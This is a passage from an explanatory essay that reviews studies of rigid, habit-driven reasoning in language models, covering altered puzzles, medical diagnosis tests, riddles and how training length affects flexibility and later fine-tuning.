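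One of these puzzles alters a famous problem about breeding rabbits. In the original, the number of pairs each month follows the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The altered version states that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without long reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model considered the same reading but dismissed it as trivial, assumed the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

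Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models overrode the conditions. In "interpretation overload", the model tries one reading after another instead of using the plain one, as with the rabbits. In "input distrust", it treats part of the user's input as a typing or translation error. One model treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. In "partial instruction attention", the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

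Assuming that an odd prompt contains a typo can be sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people who type an odd version of a famous puzzle have mistyped it. A model that solves the usual puzzle will then satisfy most of them, but it will fail a test in which every odd condition is deliberate. That failure comes from misjudging what the user wants, so it is closer to a mistake than to a capture error.

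The main comparison used seven pairs of models, each made up of a model without long reasoning and a reasoning counterpart. A separate language model read the opening paragraphs of each answer and judged whether the model had understood the changed conditions. The scores below count only answers judged to show that understanding. This is like limiting a study of capture errors to drivers who knew they had to turn off.

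| Without long reasoning → with it | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 59% → 49% | 56% → 48% | 41% → 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 45% → 33% | 51% → 35% | 74% → 38% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off → on | 46% → 24% | 55% → 27% | 74% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 55% → 49% | 61% → 49% | 66% → 52% |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | 38% → 31% | 43% → 39% | 64% → 56% |
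| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off → on | 59% → 50% | 57% → 56% | 70% → 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 58% → 57% | 42% → 40% | 80% → 66% |

Every score in the table is lower with long reasoning, although some of the differences are tiny. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, did better than ChatGPT-4o on the altered MATH500 problems but worse on the other two sets.

Across all answers to the puzzles, QwQ-32B was right 38% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 30%, although QwQ looks slightly worse in the table. QwQ got more right because it registered the changed condition far more often.

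The maths scores are also less reliable than they look, because three of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print have faulty answers:

- The answer key for (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 accepts x = −1, which makes the fraction 0/0.
- Another problem asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), using each number from 1 to 9 once, with a to f consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84.
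- The third asks for the least value of a + b when b must be greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always move a little closer to 1.

A model that solved such problems correctly would lose marks, and longer reasoning might make that more likely. The puzzles seem less prone to this flaw, since their sample answers are obvious to anyone who accepts the changed condition.

### Does longer reasoning cause the problem?

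To see where the reasoning went wrong, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of the models' reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. When a model reached a wrong answer, its later paragraphs tended to resemble the original solution more than its earlier ones did. Similarly, the chess players kept looking at the squares of the familiar mate while searching for a new solution.

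When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33% to 54%, but its score on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%.

More reasoning raised o4-mini's score on the altered MATH500 problems from 39% at the lowest effort setting to 53% at the highest, above ChatGPT-4o's 43%. The figures for o4-mini in the main comparison match those for the lowest setting, so that comparison makes it look more rigid than it is with more reasoning.

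Reminding the model to follow the instructions as written also helped. The most effective of three reminders raised Qwen3-32B's scores on the two altered maths sets to 45% and 47%, close to its scores with reasoning off. This suggests that the model could often use the new condition but had not treated it as a requirement, since a reminder would help less if the model had never registered the condition.

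### Mental sets and medical questions

The altered puzzles test habits from training, but a model could also pick up a habit from the examples in its prompt, much as Luchins's participants did from five water-jug puzzles. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested this with simple sums. "7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?" has a shortcut, because the sevens cancel, leaving 5 + 9, while "7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?" must be worked out in full. If models form mental sets, several problems without the shortcut should make them miss it in a later problem that has it.

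The results show little sign of this. When three models reasoned step by step, they took an average of three steps on the shortcut problems whether or not they had seen the longer problems first. After the longer problems, accuracy rose from 50% to 66% for two of the models and stayed at 66% for the third. Haq and colleagues interpret the use of three steps where people need one as evidence of a mental set, but the models took three steps even without seeing the longer problems. The test had only six problems of each type, so one answer changed a score by 17 percentage points.

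Medical questions can test whether models rely on habits from training. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. One describes a patient who has no brain and takes a blood thinner, a drug that would normally raise the possibility of bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o still considered such bleeding possible. About half of the questions include the option to seek more information, which is sometimes the right choice even when the usual treatment seems to fit.

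Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best models, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored about 50%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 52% and DeepSeek V3 scored 50%, although R1 had done worse than V3 on the altered puzzles. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer. Several models trained specially for medicine scored close to zero, but Kim and colleagues found that their answers had drifted off topic, so these scores are not good evidence that specialisation makes models rigid.

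These scores do not give a capture rate, because the questions have no ordinary versions for comparison. A model might also choose the wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or misreads the question. Kim and colleagues tried to use only widely taught medical knowledge, but acknowledge they have not yet shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect.

A larger medical test solves part of this problem by pairing its cases. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, wrote 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions that differ only in the decisive evidence, which changes the correct diagnosis. Their main measure is

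trap rate = altered cases given the old diagnosis ÷ ordinary cases diagnosed correctly

A model's trap rate is the percentage of its correctly diagnosed ordinary cases for which it repeats the same diagnosis on the altered twin. If a model diagnoses 800 ordinary cases correctly and repeats the diagnosis on 400 of their twins, its trap rate is 50%. The rate excludes failures on twins whose ordinary case the model also misdiagnosed. The strongest of the 17 systems did well on the ordinary cases but often failed on the altered ones. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms altogether in over 35% of its errors.

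But the test is better evidence that models overlook decisive details than that practice has made one answer too strong. A model that guessed at random between the two diagnoses would have a trap rate of 50%, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that giving the old diagnosis was a strong habit. The researchers also chose cases where the two leading diagnoses started out almost equally likely, to force models to use the evidence. The old diagnosis therefore had little advantage from being more common, unlike the route home in Norman's example.

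### Retests on newer models

A trend towards rigidity as language models grow may reverse at still larger sizes. In 2022 and 2023, Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. One task asked models to give a well-known saying an unusual ending, and larger models more often gave the usual ending. Jason Wei and colleagues then found that performance on some of these tasks improved again in still larger models.

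Models were still getting the altered puzzles wrong in 2026. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and an altered version of each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Models often gave a trick answer anyway.

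| Correct answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original riddles | 84.9% | 50.5% |
| Altered riddles | 50.7% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest, so newer models were not always more flexible. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating a straightforward question as a trick question.

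The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. People who don't know a riddle have no memorized answer to fall back on. To compare people's susceptibility with the models', we would need to test people who knew the original riddles by heart.

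The nine models also answered without extended reasoning. Other work suggests that reasoning now helps more than it hurts. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared famous probability problems with modified versions, and the models that did not reason step by step did worst. One modified problem was based on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant should switch to the remaining one. In the modified version the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended it.

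In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 52% on questions in the "default assumption hijack" category. Scores ranged from 7% for GPT-4o Mini to 87% for Claude Opus with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning appears to have added 20 points to Claude Opus's score and nothing to GPT-5.4's.

Leading models of early 2026 therefore still failed in this way, at least when they answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped in these tests, which conflicts with most of Jang's results from 2025. Developers may have improved how models reason, or careful reading may help more on the newer questions. Testing the newer models on the same altered puzzles, with reasoning on and off, would help to distinguish these explanations.

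### More training or different training?

Comparisons of reasoning models with their counterparts provide little evidence about the effect of the amount of practice. The two Qwen3 pairs, which had the largest drops, each compare the same network with long reasoning off and on. Switching it on adds no training, so those drops must come from how the model produces its answer. The same is true of the Gemini and Claude pairs.

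Better evidence comes from five versions of Qwen2.5-7B given further training by reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues found that all five did worse than the original model on the altered AIME problems, scoring 47% to 59% compared with 63%. On the altered MATH500 problems, they scored 37% to 57% compared with the original's 56%, and two of them did better than the original when all answers were counted. The extra training seems to have made some of these models less likely to act on the changed condition. But it differed in content from the earlier training, so the result is closer to a comparison of people in different careers than of people with one and ten years in the same job.

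Fascendini and colleagues came closer to measuring practice on a particular solution. They gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to complete it word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. The odds ratio for the altered version was 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance of success to 43%.

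Riddles that a model has memorised word for word probably appeared often in its training, so this result fits the idea that frequent practice makes a routine more likely to run instead of others. But the memorised riddles may also differ from the rest in ways that make their altered versions harder. Deliberately varying how often each riddle appears in training would avoid this problem.

*Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on data in which some passages were deliberately repeated 256 times, although the tests measured recall rather than wrong use of a routine. Recall of these passages improved as the model encountered the copies, peaked after the last one, and then faded as training continued on other text. Recall at the end of training was also worse in models that saw the repeated text early than in models that saw it late. Longer training can therefore weaken a routine that no longer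 appears in the training data.

Even when extra training does strengthen memory, the harm can be small. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares a normally fine-tuned model with one that had memorised its training examples too closely. The over-memorised model did better on maths questions in their usual form. When the researchers added a harmless opening such as "That's a great question!", its accuracy averaged 1.7 percentage points below the normal model's. The opening did not change the correct answer, so this result shows that the skill was more fragile, not that the model ran the wrong routine.

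Testing successive checkpoints from a model's training is the closest equivalent to testing the same learner at different stages of practice. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests checkpoints from two families of openly available models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. In one test, the examples in the prompt swap the usual labels, for instance by calling a favourable review "negative", and the model has to set aside the words' normal meanings to label a new item in the same way. In another test, all the examples have the same answer but the final question has a different one, so repeating the examples' answer is an error.

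During training, the models switched back and forth between following memorised patterns and learning from the examples in the prompt. Apertus's scores on common tests stayed stable during these switches. Longer training did not simply make the models more rigid, since later checkpoints did not follow memorised patterns more and more often. In the small character-labelling transformers, by contrast, learning from the prompt appeared and then faded.

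An OLMo 3 checkpoint trained on 4.5 trillion tokens generalised better than one trained on 4.9 trillion, so more training can leave a model less flexible. But these two checkpoints were chosen for comparison, so they do not show a general decline, and a developer could not assume that stopping earlier would help. If flexibility rises and falls during training, a different pair of checkpoints could show the opposite.

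### Longer pre-training and later fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied how the amount of pre-training affects a model's response to retraining. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving as pre-training went on. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several general tests. The larger OLMo-7B showed no such decline after the same amount of pre-training.

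The problem was that fine-tuning damaged old abilities more easily, not that the model was falling back on old habits. In experiments with much smaller models, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and it did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and changes of the same size did more damage after longer pre-training.

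A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. A network with two linear layers learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength *σ* removes *σ*² of error, but it also gives noise another way to do harm. After noise, the change in error from learning one more feature is

change in error ≥ 2*dγ*²*σ* − *σ*²

Here *d* is the number of inputs and *γ* is the size of the noise. If 2*dγ*² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 of error but adds at least 0.10 through noise, so the network ends up worse. Learning a feature of strength 2 removes 4 and adds at least 1, so it can still help. Longer training eventually reaches features so weak that learning them adds more error than it removes.

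The training schedule may also contribute. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, during pre-training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this reduction leaves the model in a "sharper" region, where small changes to the weights can cause larger changes in error. Later checkpoints from a single run have both more training and a lower learning rate, so comparing them cannot separate the two causes. In Springer's small-model experiments, every run ended with a learning rate of zero, and longer runs still produced more sensitive models.

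Rofin and colleagues describe heavily trained models as more prone to learn new features and forget old ones, nearly the opposite of the trouble that Hardwick's 20-day group had. Fine-tuning with smaller updates preserved more of the models' general abilities, even when the models fitted the new examples equally well. But Springer and colleagues found that updates can also be too small for a model to learn the new task properly, so a developer may have to give up some performance on the new task to protect what the model already knows.
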